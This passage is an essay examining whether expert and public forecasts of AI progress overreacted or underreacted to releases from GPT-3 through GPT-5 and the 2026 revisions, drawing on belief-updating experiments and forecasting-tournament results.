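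Unfortunately, hardly anyone recorded the right data in 2023. The surveys of researchers asked mostly different people each time, and the polls asked about feelings. The Metaculus series is long enough, but it is a series of dates, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is too volatile for a rational person unless one also knows how uncertain that person was. For expected values, the squared changes should match the fall in variance. The swings of about 20, 15 and 20 years in the easier Metaculus question have squares that add up to roughly 1,000, which is the variance of a forecast with a standard deviation of 32 years. Someone who expected general AI in the 2050s could easily have been that unsure, so the round trip after GPT-3 looks bad but doesn't prove overreaction. (Metaculus also reports medians, not the averages that the theorem is about.)

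The Metaculus probability of human-level AI before 2040 is better suited to the test, and it ended above 95%. If it had started at 50% and risen in two equal steps, the movement would have been 0.10 and the fall in uncertainty 0.20. A steady climb to near certainty doesn't fit overreaction, but a single series can't show underreaction.

The test also can't detect neglect, though it can detect effects of vividness that fade. Someone who ignores a piece of news has the same beliefs as someone who never received it, so they pass. A researcher who ignored GPT-3 and PaLM, and whose beliefs then jumped once, in 2023, would look rational.

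### Weak and strong evidence

In experiments by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones. These results are relevant to how far a vivid but uninformative release could shift people's beliefs.

Participants knew that a computer had picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability. They saw how many diamonds and spades each deck held, then one card from the chosen deck, and gave the probability that it was the green one. If 50.5% of the green deck are spades and 49.5% of the purple deck are, a spade should move someone from 50% to 50.5%. If the shares are 90% and 10%, it should move them to 90%. Augenblick and colleagues summarise the answers with a curve,

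perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

where S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this curve people would say 51.1% in the first case and 83% in the second. They get it about right when the correct answer is 64%.

The published version adds a test closer to everyday life. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning before and after particular events in an imaginary game. A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence of who will win than one in the first quarter. The fans allowed for this, but not enough, so they overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people usually know which outcome a piece of news favors but have only a rough idea of how strong the evidence is, so they treat all news as closer to medium strength than it is.

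The table applies the curve to the illustrative likelihood ratios for each release.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Ratio as people would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and the scaling law | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Results of early 2022 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| ChatGPT's abilities | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Demand for ChatGPT | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| All of these, for an informed reader | 14 | 13 |
| ChatGPT and the demand for it, for a newcomer | 12 | 5.8 |

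Even over all the releases, an informed reader with this bias would end up almost exactly where they should. A newcomer who started at 20% would reach only 59% instead of 75% because of the bias, so it doesn't explain why people moved so far in 2023.

This overreaction could have misled people who followed the news every day. In the spring of 2023 there was a new demonstration, product or alarming quotation most mornings. Someone who started at 50% and saw thirty of these, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.02, would be justified in moving to 64%. If they reacted to each one separately, following the curve, they would reach 79%. The real error may have been larger, since thirty posts about one ability of GPT-4 are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty. But participants who saw three cards at once gave too little weight to the number of cards, so someone who read a weekly summary might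 not have overreacted at all.

The theory assumes that people pay attention to the signal. Augenblick and colleagues say that it doesn't cover people who ignore weak information, and a later paper, *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argues that the pattern can fail to hold when people neglect several features of a signal at once. The typical researcher in 2022 had overlooked PaLM rather than underweighted it.

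### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

If 2023 was a correction, people's earlier beliefs should have turned out too low. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a good test of this because its 169 superforecasters and subject experts made their forecasts between June and October 2022. They had money and reputation at stake, and had to argue with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

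| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four forecasts cover much the same progress, so they shouldn't count as four separate failures. But they all err in the same direction, and the superforecasters were badly wrong. General caution about technology can't explain this, because the same people expected far too much of green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

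Across all 38 resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individually neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, which is roughly what the informed reader does. Some of the best forecasters in the world seem to have had access to the curves in 2022 but given them too little weight.

The neglect was fairly narrow. Open Philanthropy studied a separate Metaculus tournament in which 69 questions about AI progress had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of new papers, and they showed no bias across all the questions combined. Their forecasts were too low on what the models could do, the subject on which GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM were most informative.

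If the superforecasters had raised their odds on these four results by a factor of 1.8, roughly the revision the AI Impacts surveys imply for researchers, their average probability would have risen from 9.7% to 16%. This suggests that a revision of that size was somewhat too small, though the questions are too different for the comparison to be more than a rough guide.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts made after 2023 show whether people went on to overestimate AI progress. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked the public to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents followed the project on social media or read its newsletter, and half expected machines that could do every task by 2030. They should therefore have been the people most likely to overestimate progress because of its vividness.

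| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
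| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The first, second and fifth starting values include o3, which OpenAI announced while people were still answering.)

The forecasters' predictions about capability were close on average, and more often too low than too high. Their predictions about adoption were much worse. They started from an outdated revenue figure, but even from the correct one, about $6.4 billion, the two- to threefold annual growth that many of them assumed gives at most $19 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. They also expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did, an understandable mistake for people who spent so much time thinking about AI themselves.

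Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Kokotajlo, who expected it by 2030, came 41st of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A year of benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence of whose date for human-level AI is right. Someone can predict every score correctly and still think the scores have little to do with replacing workers.

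*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario co-written by Kokotajlo and Lifland in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, is the clearest case here of forecasts that were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. Even these forecasts were off by a quarter to a third, whereas the superforecasters of 2022 had given a 2% chance to something that happened.

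### GPT-5 and a disappointed public

If a vivid release can make people overrate progress, a dull one should be able to make them underrate it. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, is the best example so far.

Many people had waited more than two years for GPT-5 and expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The launch presentation included bar charts whose bars didn't match their numbers. OpenAI removed its older models from ChatGPT the same day, and users who had grown fond of GPT-4o complained that its replacement was cold. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The software meant to send hard questions to a slower reasoning model also failed for part of the first day, which Altman admitted made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Critics of scaling, including Marcus, took the launch as a sign that they had been right.

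The measurements look quite different. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours 17 minutes, up from about five minutes for GPT-4. That is roughly 4.7 doublings in 29 months, or one every six months, slightly faster than the seven-month doubling time METR had reported for the period since 2019. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. The record in September 2024 was 137, and a rise of 14 points a year gives almost exactly 150 by August 2025.

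The model people compared GPT-5 with explains both the disappointment and the measurements. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 since GPT-4, and o1 alone had covered 17 of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who already used o3 saw a small improvement, much as the developers who used text-davinci-002 had seen little new in ChatGPT. A company that releases the same total progress in smaller pieces gives the public fewer occasions to notice it.

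An informed reader should hardly have changed their view. If a model this close to the trend had an 80% chance under the scaling hypothesis and a 70% chance under the plateau hypothesis, the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, slightly in favour of scaling. Lowering confidence in scaling from 90% to 80% would have required a ratio of 0.44, meaning a result more than twice as probable under a plateau. Readers who had taken OpenAI's hints seriously and expected a model well above the trend could reasonably have been disappointed, but they should have lowered their forecast only to the trend.

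Some commentators also concluded that making models bigger no longer improved them. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 had taken less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, so it was a poor test of that conclusion.

The forecasts for 2025, made seven months before GPT-5, offer a rough check on the pessimists. By the end of the year, most benchmark scores were close to or above the median forecast, so anyone who had lowered those forecasts in August would have made them less accurate.

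### The revisions of 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It fixes one of the main faults of the older surveys by questioning the same people each time.

In the summer of 2025 the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question nine months later and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

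The superforecasters had started lower and moved about twice as far, which fits people still catching up. Those months had no release as famous as ChatGPT to set off a wave of first contacts, and the informed groups moved more than the public, the reverse of what first contact predicts. Most individuals changed little. 15% of people moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point, so their changes partly cancelled out in the average.

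The panel still underestimated the speed of progress on specific questions. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard section of the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The result is less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three of them.

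In a similar case in the spring, the experts' median forecast for the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. Most of the increase the experts expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

People who follow AI for a living had the same trouble. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions made in mid-January for the whole year. By early March, the one about the length of software tasks already looked clearly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and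 AI researchers somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd counts his own March 2025 forecasts among those that were too slow, though critics at the time had accused him of believing the companies' hype.

In November 2026 the forecasters behind *AI 2027* also brought their forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's own contribution. If that is right, AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though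 the scenario's other predictions had been running late. Nobody had this kind of evidence in 2023, and the forecasters who responded to it already had nothing more to learn from using a chatbot.

### Too far or not far enough

The typical revision in 2023 was too small, judging by what can be checked by December 2026. Forecasts made just before it were much too low. Forecasts by people who had revised a lot were about right for 2025, and most forecasts since then have been too low again. Beliefs also did not drift back in the years after ChatGPT, which they should have done if vividness had been the main cause. The date for the harder Metaculus question kept moving earlier until the end of 2024, and the panel's experts raised their forecasts in 2026.

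That last point is weaker than it looks, because o1, o3 and their successors were released in the meantime. Suppose a vivid impression of ChatGPT raised someone's estimate from 50% to 80% in early 2023, then faded completely by 2025. By then, the reasoning models might have justified an estimate of 75% on their own, so a survey would show little change.

The answer also differs by group. It is well established for researchers and superforecasters, whose forecasts are on record. Some people in the spring of 2023 expected a GPT-4-sized leap every few months and were wrong within a year, but nobody surveyed them. Nobody can yet score the forecasts people care about most, which are the dates for general AI. The median expert on the panel thinks that if a majority of the panel ever agrees that general AI exists, it will do so around 2050. Lifland and colleagues expect something close to general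 AI within about a year. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of over twenty years between people who have seen the same results.

Of the five explanations, neglected evidence and first contact fit the record best, though for most researchers it's hard to tell which of the two applies. Adoption and experts' warnings explain some of the change in informed people's views and perhaps most of the growth in public concern, which came only months after ChatGPT's release. Rethinking fits Kokotajlo, Cotra and Bengio, who all described doing it. Vividness seems to have determined when many people changed their views, and the case of GPT-5 suggests that it still does, but there is little sign that it made the typical expert overreact.

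### Right for the wrong reasons

None of this shows that the people who moved in 2023 had reasoned well. Suppose a quarter of them had weighed the evidence carefully and the rest had simply taken fright. Suppose also that careful people had a 70% chance of ending up with a forecast that later events supported, and frightened people a 40% chance. Then the share of careful people among those who turned out to be right is

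(0.25 × 0.7) / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 37%

So most of those who could claim in 2026 to have seen it coming would have been lucky.

Alexander graded the forecasts for particular tasks in a 2016 survey of AI researchers and found them astonishingly good. AI had managed six tasks earlier than the median forecast and six later, and the researchers had correctly named 2023 as the year it would write a decent high-school history essay. A new group of researchers answered the same questions in 2022, and AI managed nine tasks earlier than they expected and none later. Alexander suspects that both groups simply gave a number of years that sounded right, always placing moderately hard tasks five or ten years away, and that this happened to be correct in 2016.

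A better check is to look at predictions that would differ depending on whether someone changed their view for good or bad reasons. Someone persuaded by the trend lines should have expected GPT-5 to perform about as it did, and its launch should not have changed their view. Someone frightened by ChatGPT had no particular reason to expect that, and may well have relaxed when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. Comparing accuracy across subjects also helps. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the best forecasters of AI got their results largely by taking straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents, but its predictions about politics and culture mostly failed. This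 pattern fits a good method for one kind of question better than it fits general alarm.

Progress stayed on trend, but for reasons that few people could have given in 2023. Someone might have predicted in March 2023 that progress would continue because OpenAI would keep making GPT-4 bigger. They would have been right about the pace but largely wrong about the cause, since much of the later progress came from training models to reason.
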